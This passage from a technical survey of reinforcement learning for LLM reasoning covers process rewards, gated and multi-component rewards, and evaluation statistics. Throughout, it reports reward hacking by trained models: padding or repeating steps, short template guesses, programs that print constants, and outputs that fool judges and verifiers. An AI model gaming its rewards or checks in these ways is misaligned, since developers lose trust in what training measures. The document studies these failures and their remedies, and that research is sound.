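Even the choice of baseline can create an exploit. In another version, the program subtracted the average score per step in the other answers to the same question. This baseline penalized answers with more steps, so the model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which left the PRM no separate steps to score.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned step rewards

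DeepSeek tried PRMs early in developing DeepSeek-R1 and then dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists DeepSeek's reasons. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. A model-based PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained separately to stay up to date. DeepSeek also avoided learned scorers of whole answers in its large-scale reasoning training because it feared reward hacking.

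The experiments on PURE and those by Gao's team support the concern about hacking, but "inevitably" is too strong. Training with PURE's combined reward was stable with a verifier on only 10% of the problems, and Clip and Delta removed the incentive to pad. However, those experiments used much smaller models and shorter training, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find a new exploit. Steps also remain hard to define in a long trace with doubts, restarts and half-finished ideas, although mathematics solutions split fairly naturally at line breaks.

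### Paying for good steps only in correct answers

A simple defence is to count the reasoning score only when the answer is correct. *ReCode* (whose method was first called Posterior-GRPO) does this for programming. It gives 1 point for the right format and 1 point if the program passes all its tests. If the program passes, it also gives up to 1 point for the quality of the reasoning. The reasoning scorer was trained on pairs made by having a 32-billion-parameter model deliberately improve or damage a piece of reasoning.

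Without the gate, the reasoning score rose to nearly its maximum within 50 updates while the model's programming stopped improving. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. Across several programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with rewards for correctness and format, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score.

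This gain came from a rather inaccurate scorer. On 219 pairs of reasoning texts that the researchers had checked by hand, it scored the better text higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gate keeps the scorer's errors from rewarding failed programs, but among programs that pass, the model can still raise its reward by writing whatever the scorer rates highly.

GRPO can also magnify small errors in the scorer. Suppose all four answers to a question are right, three have a reasoning score of 0.50 and one has 0.54. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the fourth answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same advantages they would get if only the fourth were right. This helps training if the 0.04 difference reflects better reasoning, but harms it if the difference is noise.

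Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use the PRM to filter training data rather than as a reward. In their method, PROF, the policy writes more answers than training needs. PROF ranks the correct answers by their average step score and discards the lowest. It also discards some of the wrong answers, either at random or by removing those with the highest step scores. GRPO then trains the policy on the rest with an ordinary correctness reward.

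Such a filter should remove, for example, a flawed solution to a puzzle about four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit. The solution begins by weighing the first two coins against the other two, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine, but its final answer of two weighings is correct. Claude, acting as judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right answers in a sample of 2,000 from a 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half of the right answers that the PRM ranked lower removed 66% of the flawed ones, which reduced their share from 26% to about 18%. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones, so the PRM helped only moderately.

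Even so, filtering worked better than paying the same scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Model | GRPO | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, right answers only | PROF, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The models in the second column learned to write long, repetitive steps that raised the average score, which is the dilution shown in the earlier table. The damage was greatest for Llama, probably because the PRM had learned from Qwen's solutions. When the PRM was also used to choose among Llama's wrong answers, accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO, so filtering can still fail when the scorer is poorly matched to the model. Ye and colleagues also found slightly fewer flaws in right answers after training (6% instead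 of 8%), again with Claude as the judge.

Both methods discard any information the PRM provides about good steps in wrong answers. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to keep some of it. The method subtracts the average step score for wrong answers from each wrong answer's step scores, so that they rank wrong answers against one another without favouring fluent ones as a group.

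### Values from fresh trees

TreeRL needs no learned scorer because it calculates step values from the verifier's results in a new tree for each question. Hou and colleagues call the resulting signals "inherently resistant to reward hacking".

The claim holds for the exploits that PURE and Gao's team observed. A "Happy Birthday" answer fails the verifier, whatever score a PRM would give its first step. A filler step doesn't change the share of endings that succeed, so it earns no credit for improving on the previous step. The values also can't go out of date, because each tree comes from the latest policy.

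But these values are only as accurate as the verifier. Suppose a question has eight endings. Four follow a step that introduces a trick, and the verifier wrongly accepts them. The other four are honest attempts that fail. The trick step gets a value of 1, and the question as a whole gets 0.5. TreeRL's formula then gives the trick step an advantage of 0.5 and the honest alternative −0.5, so training reinforces the exact step that caused the verifier's error.

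A run with PURE shows how quickly a verifier's mistakes can do harm. The run kept the verifier and doubled the weight of the step scores. For 360 updates, no highly repetitive answer counted as correct. Then the verifier began to accept some long, repetitive answers, and the model's accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving such answers zero points didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed. The doubled step scores may have contributed to the collapse, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's mistakes, but it does show that checking the final answer is not enough to keep bad text out of the positive examples.

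Building fresh trees also doesn't show whether the reasoning is sound. If the invalid first weighing in the coin problem usually leads to the answer "two", it gets a high value in every tree.

### Model judges as rewards

A project can replace a PRM that outputs only numbers with a language model that reads the reasoning, writes an assessment and then gives a score, often by following a rubric (a list of criteria). Liu and colleagues report that these judges usually select answers better than number-only scorers built on the same model, but are slower. PURE's developers hope that these judges could also catch empty or repetitive answers.

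A judge is still a learned scorer that the policy can exploit. In a 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list ways to do so, such as hiding errors and writing in a style that the judge scores highly. They argue that when a judge's judgements replace human ones, the policy learns to satisfy the judge's preferences and exploit its blind spots. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists common hacks of reasoning rewards: thinking without solving, too few steps, meaningless repetition, and right answers from wrong logic. These largely match the behaviour described above.

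In the *H²R* experiment, the judge gave fairly good ratings to about a third of the wrong proofs, so a policy trained on its ratings alone could learn to write that kind of wrong proof.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write web applications and deducts points for individual lines of code, based on compiler messages, an automatic code checker and a language-model judge. The compiler and checker don't depend on a model's opinion. A persuasive comment in the code might sway the judge, but it can't make broken code compile. The comparison model received no line-level penalties, so comparing the two models can't show how much the judge contributed or whether the policy learned to exploit it.

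## How a combined reward is gamed even when each component is sound

Training can go wrong even when no component has a flaw for the policy to exploit. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mathematics run whose reward was the sum of three scores, each worth up to 1 point, for correct answers, the required format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the model switched to short, well-formatted, wrong answers. The average accuracy score fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, so the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973.

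Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking. All three scores still measured what they were supposed to, but summing them let the policy trade accuracy for higher scores on the other two.

### How different answers get the same score

Adding the scores hides which components an answer satisfied. A correct, well-formatted answer that is too long and a short, well-formatted answer that is wrong both score 2, so GRPO can't distinguish them from the total alone.

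The policy then favors the easy components because it can make nearly every answer short and well formatted, even on problems it can't solve. Early in training, most of the differences in total reward therefore come from format and length, and GRPO reinforces those differences.

Once the shortcut is common, GRPO can penalize correct answers. Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group are short, well formatted and wrong, so they get 2 points each. The eighth is correct but fails on format and length, so it gets 1 point. The mean is 1.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, which gives the only correct answer an advantage of −2.65. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that the other reward components can give a correct answer a negative advantage.

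As accuracy falls, more groups of eight answers also contain no correct one, so training on those groups can't favour correctness. If all problems were equally hard, the share of such groups would be 9% at an accuracy of 25.8% and 47% at 9.0%.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each component i, it tracks the average score μ, the standard deviation σ and the latest change in the average, Δ. If there are K components and μ̄ is the mean of their averages, the default settings give

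$$w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}, \qquad U_i = \ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\left(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

The three factors raise the weight of a component that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. Suppose training switched to AMRP at step 40 of the run above, when accuracy was 0.09, format and length were about 0.94 each, and none had changed recently. If every score is either 0 or 1, the accuracy weight is about 2.87 and the other two are about 0.06 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length would then score 2.87, and a short, well-formatted, wrong one would score 0.13.

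The table shows average results on three mathematics tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 10,000 problems. DRBO is an earlier method that also changes the weights during training.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, favouring components that recently improved | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
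| DRBO, favouring low scores | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by 18 points, while training with AMRP raised it by almost 5. Yet the model trained with equal weights has the higher average across the three criteria (75.35 versus 66.75), because the average uses the same equal weighting that lowered accuracy. A team that chose a model by this average would pick the one that solves fewer problems. Yuan and colleagues attribute AMRP's lower format and length scores to hard problems, where long solutions often hit the 3,000-token limit before the model could close the required tags.

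A larger fixed weight for accuracy helped less. With a weight of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, the model reached 45.9%, still ten points below its accuracy before training. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on accuracy alone, so they can't show whether the format and length rewards were worth including.

Equal weights did not always do harm. They raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model from 8.5% to 15.9%, although AMRP raised it to 18.6%. With PPO instead of GRPO, the Qwen3 model scored 54.3% under equal weights, which suggests that much of the damage depends on GRPO. When the components were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, equal weights scored 78.9 and AMRP scored 79.5.

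### A theorem about easy rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that in a simple model of training, an easy component always wins if the reward treats it the same as a harder one. The model has a primary component P, such as correctness, and an auxiliary component A, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three behaviours:

- doing nothing useful, which earns neither component
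- the easy behaviour, which always earns A and also earns P with probability η
- the wanted behaviour, which earns both with probability η and otherwise earns P alone with probability ρ, or nothing

The theorem covers every symmetric aggregation rule f that pays more for one success than for none, and at least as much for two. Symmetric means that f(1, 0) = f(0, 1), so being correct but long pays the same as being short but wrong. The expected rewards then differ by

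$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{easy}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{wanted}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the easy behaviour towards 1, whatever its initial value.

They give an example with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, in which the developers actually value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 but train on the equal average:

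| Behaviour | Chance of earning P | Chance of earning A | Training reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Wanted | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The wanted behaviour is worth more than four times as much as the easy one, but the easy one earns 0.045 more reward in training. Li and colleagues calculated the average updates for a policy that starts with the wanted behaviour 45% of the time and the easy one 5% of the time. The wanted behaviour becomes more common at first. The difference in reward is small, so the easy behaviour takes over slowly, but after about 10,000 updates the policy chooses it 99% of the time.

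Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the developers want. If they valued both components equally, the easy behaviour would be the better one. In this model, hacking occurs only if ρ times the true weight of P exceeds the true weight of A. The theorem also describes only the long run and leaves out GRPO's limits on how far the policy can move.

### Why a small weight can fail

Training with the weights the developers want, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, would give the wanted behaviour the higher expected reward. However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of these weights.

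Suppose a group of eight contains no correct answer and one short answer. If brevity has weight w, the short answer scores w and the other seven score 0. The mean is w/8 and the standard deviation is w√7/8, so the short answer's advantage is

$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The weight on brevity cancels, so a short wrong answer gets 2.65 whether that weight is 0.5 or 0.1. The only correct answer in a group gets the same value when correctness is the sole reward. With K short answers among n wrong ones, each short answer gets √((n − K)/K).

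The weight matters again as soon as the group contains a correct answer:

| Group of eight | Short wrong answer's advantage, brevity weight 0.5 | Same, brevity weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One short wrong answer, seven long wrong ones | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| One short wrong answer, one long correct one, six long wrong ones | 1.73 | −0.08 |

A small weight therefore works on problems the policy sometimes solves but not on those it almost never solves. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model was right about 5% of the time before training. At that rate, if every problem were equally hard, two-thirds of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one.

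Li and colleagues also calculated which weights are safe when no answer can earn both components. At ρ = 0.9, any brevity weight smaller than the correctness weight was safe. At ρ = 0.3, the brevity weight had to be below about a fifth of the correctness weight, even for a policy that mostly showed the wanted behaviour at the start. For a policy that mostly showed the easy behaviour at the start, even a brevity weight of a thousandth of the correctness weight was unsafe. A training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight that is safe for some of them can be unsafe for others.

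Not dividing by the standard deviation, as in ASTRO, keeps the weight in the update. In the same simple model, the policy then learns the wanted behaviour as long as the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is less than ρ. But Li and colleagues' main runs without the division used equal weights, so they don't test this remedy. AMRP can also have this problem, because it never sets a weight to zero. If a group has no correct answers, format and length still determine all the advantages.

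### Normalizing each component separately

Two other methods change how GRPO normalizes rewards, but they address different faults.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward components whose scores vary by different amounts. If the components are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with GRPO's advantage is that component's standard deviation divided by the total reward's. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component hardly affects training.

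Ichihara and colleagues saw this when they trained a Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese, with rewards for translation quality and readability. The readability reward varied more. In one example, the model earned 0.99 for readability by answering entirely in simple English.

MO-GRPO calculates a standardized score for each component separately and adds the results:

$$A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,g} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}$$

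Here r_{i,g} is the score of answer g on component i. Two uncorrelated components now each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for translations from the GRPO-trained model.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) addresses the detail lost when GRPO standardizes a combined reward. If one of two answers earns neither component, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one component or both. GDPO standardizes each component separately before adding them, so the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41 when the other answer earns both. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch so that using more components doesn't make the updates larger. In training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use tools, using GDPO instead of GRPO raised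 average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

The problem in the theorem arises when components have equal influence but one is easier to earn, so equalizing their influence does not solve it. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the smallest model initially gave correct answers 6.8% of the time, short answers 2.4% of the time and negative answers 0.7% of the time. The standard deviations over all answers were therefore about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08. Rewards for short or negative answers still came to dominate training even though correctness varied most, so unequal variance does not explain these results.

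Normalizing each reward separately can even make the easy behaviour take over sooner, because it magnifies a rare success. The theorem doesn't cover MO-GRPO, but in Li and colleagues' calculations for the same example, the easy behaviour reaches 99% after about 7,200 updates with MO-GRPO, sooner than with GRPO. When they raised η from 0.1 to 0.2 and kept the same starting point, MO-GRPO preserved the wanted behaviour but GRPO did not.

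GDPO reduces the damage, but training still favors easy rewards. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps while its correctness score dropped. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO. On AIME, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GDPO with equal weights reached 52.5%, above GRPO's 37.5% but below the 55.9% before training. Adding AMRP's weights raised it to 57.2%.

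### Tests on mathematics and code

Li and colleagues tested several aggregation rules by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Each run combined correctness with one auxiliary reward. The brevity reward went to answers under 200 tokens. The sign reward went to negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems have one, so this component was deliberately unsound. The table gives pass@4 after 500 steps, in percent:

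| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Sign, 1.7B | Sign, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for the other | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Minimum | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Constraint | 14.0 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

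With the brevity reward and equal weights, the models stopped reasoning and wrote a guess in a nine-token template. With the sign reward, nearly every answer became negative. The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked in only one of the four cases, which shows that a weight that is safe for one model is hard to transfer to another. For the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried sign weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but almost 100% of answers were eventually negative at every weight.

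The theorem does not cover the minimum, because a short wrong answer earns nothing under that rule. The minimum probably failed because a long correct answer also earns nothing. The policy therefore earns a reward only for answers that are both short and correct, and guessing is the fastest way to produce some of them.

The constraint adjusted the auxiliary reward's weight so that at least half of the answers would satisfy that reward. Once enough answers did, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The models trained for brevity were still writing nine-token guesses at the end of training. They had probably stopped producing the worked solutions that a correctness reward could have reinforced. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model also failed to prevent the collapse when it was small, and it prevented learning when it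 was large.

The test conditions gave guessing an unusual advantage. Training cut off answers at 512 tokens, and the untrained models' answers averaged almost 500, so many probably ended before reaching a result. The collapsed 4-billion-parameter model guessed correctly 21% of the time, up from 5% for its answers before training.

An experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model allowed 4,096 tokens and rewarded answers under 512 tokens. With equal weights on correctness and length, the model collapsed to nine-token answers early in training, then partly recovered and ended at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when only correctness was rewarded. With the sign reward, accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then fell to 4.4%.

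Programming tests gave similar results. The auxiliary reward went either to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, or to programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program can. When only correctness was rewarded, pass@4 was 32.5% for the smaller model and 59.3% for the larger. Adding the 60-millisecond reward with equal weight lowered these to 9.6% and 35.0%, and using the 3-millisecond reward instead lowered them to 0% and 10.8%. In the published examples, the trained model's program prints a constant without reading its input.

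### Trust-Anchored Gating

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), is a form of gating. For two components, the reward is

$$f_{\text{TAG}}(P,A) = P\,\frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct one gets 0.5 and a short correct one gets 1. Unlike the minimum, TAG still rewards a correct answer that is too long. In a group with no correct answers, every reward is zero, so brevity has no effect. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, a policy trained with TAG learns the intended behaviour for any positive λ, provided η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. *ToTRL*'s all-or-nothing reward also gives wrong answers no partial credit.

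The new part of TAG is a way to choose the primary component, or anchor, automatically. TAG trains a separate copy of the model on each component alone for 300 steps, then measures how far each copy has moved from the original. The measure is the log ratio of the copy's probability to the original model's, averaged over the tokens the copy generates. The component with the lowest average becomes the anchor. The idea is that a reward with an easy exploit will pull the model towards text the original would rarely have generated.

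For the smaller Qwen3 model, the average was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. This means the brevity copy's tokens had become about 32 times as probable on average, and the correctness copy's about 1.3 times. TAG chose correctness in every experiment. However, useful training can also change a model a lot, especially when the aim is to teach it to write trees. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip this step and apply the gate.

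On mathematics with the brevity reward, TAG shortened the two smaller Qwen3 models' answers by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone. It lowered pass@4 from 48.1% to 45.3% and from 63.4% to 58.1%. Results with one answer per problem show larger losses for some models:

| Model, with brevity reward | Correctness only | Equal weights | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.0 | 11.9 | 28.2 |
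| Qwen3 4B | 50.3 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8 | 57.9 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.6 | 26–29 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 55–62 | 62.7 |

The paper reports Llama's scores with equal weights only as ranges that also cover other methods. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model could solve many problems while staying under its 128-token limit, so equal weights did not make it resort to guessing, and TAG had little or no advantage.

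TAG also made wrong answers shorter. About 7% of the smallest model's answers were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after TAG. The gate gives those answers no credit, but the model learns to write shorter correct answers and this carries over to wrong ones. Part of the reduction in tokens therefore comes from shorter wrong answers.

TAG did better when the auxiliary reward was unsound. With the sign reward, its pass@4 was 49.4% and 63.2%, about the same as with training on correctness alone. On programs with the 60-millisecond reward, its pass@4 was 35.5% and 59.5%, slightly higher than with training on correctness alone, and the programs ran 14% and 11% faster.

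Liu and colleagues found similar benefits from a gate that gives the length reward only to correct answers, with a much looser length limit. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers over the 4,000-token limit. The gate raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its answers over the limit.

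TAG needs a single component that clearly comes first, and the proof covers only two components, each worth 0 or 1. The tests, however, included runs that combined three rewards, for correctness, brevity and sign. In these runs, equal weights reduced the two smaller Qwen3 models to less than 2% accuracy, while TAG kept them at 25.5% and 45.2%.

### Rewards for branching and variety

The collapses described so far came from rewards for brevity, format, negative answers and speed, which do not depend on whether the reasoning forms a tree. There is little direct evidence about rewards for branches or variety, and even less about rewards for tree depth or the number of backtracks.

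The clearest test is by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can pause its reasoning, try several paths, summarize them and continue. They compared a reward for correctness, a reward for using such branches, and a schedule that used the correctness reward for 80% of the steps and the branching reward for the rest:

| Reward | Answers with branches | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
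|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 13.6 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 69.7 | 82.6 |
| Branching | 80.3 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 59.4 | 81.7 |
| Alternating | 63.0 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 67.5 | 84.5 |

The branching reward made branches almost six times as common and lowered the AMC score by 10 points. The alternating schedule recovered most of that loss but did not consistently improve on rewarding correctness alone. The branching reward did far less damage than the brevity reward, which caused collapses, perhaps because a model can add branches and still solve the problem.

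The paper defines two rewards for branching, and both require a correct answer. If the comparison used one of them, this gate did not prevent the loss, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the alternating schedule, a correct answer earns 1.2 points with branches and 1 point without. If all eight answers in a group are correct and only one has branches, that one gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The division makes these advantages the same however small the bonus is, so training on easy problems discourages correct solutions without branches. TAG has the same weakness, because a gate only prevents wrong answers from outscoring correct ones.

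Gates also don't ensure that the branches differ. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, trained their own version of Parallel-R1 and had GPT-5 mini rate how similar the two paths were in 1,156 of its branching passages. In 62% of the pairs, the similarity score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Many branches were the same solution in different words, so counting branches would overstate how much the model had explored.

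Their remedy adds a bonus of 0.1 points if the two paths begin with different tokens. The bonus applies in only two of every ten training steps, to keep it from overriding correctness. Single-answer scores were 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than Parallel-R1's on four mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose from 37.1% to 43.3%, although another table in the paper gives 40.2% for the same setting. The paths also shared far fewer words. However, a model can earn the bonus by starting the second path with "Alternatively" and repeating the first solution. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that different openings don't guarantee different strategies.

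*ThreadWeaver* (2025), another system for parallel reasoning, rewards a model for splitting its work into branches that can run at the same time. The paper notes that a model could exploit this reward by creating redundant branches. The system caps the reward, gives it a small weight and limits each answer to 40,000 tokens. The paper reports that the capped reward was enough to keep reasoning quality from falling, but as the earlier calculation shows, a small weight alone would be weak protection under GRPO.

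Other methods reward variety among the separate answers to a question. *DSDR* (2026) gives this bonus only to correct answers, so the model can still learn from a group in which every answer is correct. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding a variety bonus to the reward as extremely sensitive to the relative scales of the two. Multiplying quality by variety avoids the need to set a weight. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplication did better than addition on one test of open-ended writing and about the same on two others.

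GRPO can also cancel a bonus for variety. If two answers earn a bonus for differing from each other, both get the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that any such shared bonus has no effect when GRPO uses two answers per question. With eight answers, GRPO keeps about 43% of the intended effect of a bonus based on pairs.

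## Checking whether the tree improves the answer and whether the answer depends on it

A model trained to reason in trees can improve even if the trees contribute nothing, because it also gets more training and often writes more. A sensible-looking tree may have no influence on the answer that follows it. An evaluation therefore has to test both whether the tree improves the answer and whether the answer depends on it. These tests require problems with known answers, and some also require editing a trace and letting the model continue from it.

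### Compare at equal tokens

In an invented example, a model solves 62% of a test set when it writes a 6,000-token tree for each problem, and 58% when it writes a single 1,500-token chain. The tree scores four points higher but uses four times as many tokens. A majority vote over four chains uses the same 6,000 tokens and solves 64%, so voting is the better use of the tokens here.

The token count should include the tokens used by any model that scores the branches. Time should be compared separately, because four chains can run in parallel, while the branches of a tree written as one text are generated one after another.

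*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared majority voting with several more elaborate prompting methods at equal budgets of up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Voting usually matched or beat them. On the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts did considerably worse than voting with GPT-3.5, but with GPT-4 it did much better than the other methods because they soon stopped improving. The search relies on the model's own ratings of partial solutions, which probably explains why it needed the stronger model.

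Voting works badly when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. If the right answer needs a majority of three independent attempts, voting raises an accuracy of 60% to 65% but lowers an accuracy of 40% to 35%. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports results on PhantomWiki, a test with questions about a computer-generated fictional world. A standard agent scored 0.266 with one run and 0.247 with a vote over ten runs. An agent that splits its work into many reasoning threads scored 0.369 for about the same number of tokens. According to the paper, independent runs tended to fail in similar ways, so voting rarely recovered the right answer.

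If a verifier will choose the final answer, the right measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Yu and colleagues found that branching beat separate sampling on this measure for the same number of tokens, even when the forks were placed at random, because branches share their beginnings. This advantage disappears if nothing can pick out the right answer, so both methods need to be tested with the same selection rule.

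A tree written in one trace also differs from separate chains because each new branch can build on earlier ones. Papers disagree on whether this helps. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a vote over separate attempts beat successive attempts on AIME 2025 for all three models tested. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite at equal compute, but some of its differences are tiny. With six chains from one model, its preferred voting rule solved 18 AIME 2024 problems (60.0%) and a plain majority vote solved 17 (56.7%).

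### Check that the test can show the difference

The earlier formula for the error in a step's value also gives the standard error of a test score, with the number of problems in place of the number of rollouts. At 30% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is about 8 points. At 60% on 200 problems, it is about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly ±7 points. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports the same interval for its 200-question tests and treats its small effects as provisional.

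Testing both methods on the same problems helps because only the problems on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the invented example used 200 problems, of which only voting solved 12 and only the tree solved 8, voting would lead by 2 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so the lead could easily be chance. At this rate of disagreement, a 2-point lead would equal two standard errors with about 1,000 problems.

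Many published tests are far smaller. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points depending on the random seed. They call these figures standard deviations, but 30 independent answers can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures probably describe the full range. When they retested several small models trained with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the normal variation of the starting model. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changed scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware changed them by up to 8. Each model should therefore run at its own best temperature, and all models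 should use the same hardware and software.

Repeated sampling reduces only one part of the error. With K attempts on each of n problems, the squared standard error is

$$\frac{V_{\text{problems}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{attempts}}}{nK}$$

The first variance measures how much the success rate differs between problems, and the second measures how much the result differs between attempts at the same problem. More attempts reduce only the second term.

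*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) provides figures for estimating both terms. Its model averaged 27.7% on AIME 2024 with eight attempts per problem, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 repeats. That implies a variance between attempts at the same problem of 0.02² × 30 × 8 = 0.096. The total variance for a single attempt is 0.277 × 0.723 = 0.200, which leaves 0.104 for differences between problems. With only 30 problems, those differences alone give a standard error of 5.9 points, however many attempts the model makes. Pass@8 varied more than the average did, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across repeats.

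Repeated sampling also can't show whether a training run was lucky. Checking that requires a second run with a different seed. Repeated sampling doesn't correct for memorized test problems either, or for choosing the checkpoint with the highest test score.

### Count the branches that differ

Extra branches help only if they can succeed where the others fail. If four independent branches each fail 40% of the time, all four fail together 2.6% of the time. If the four branches instead repeat one solution in different words, they all fail together 40% of the time.

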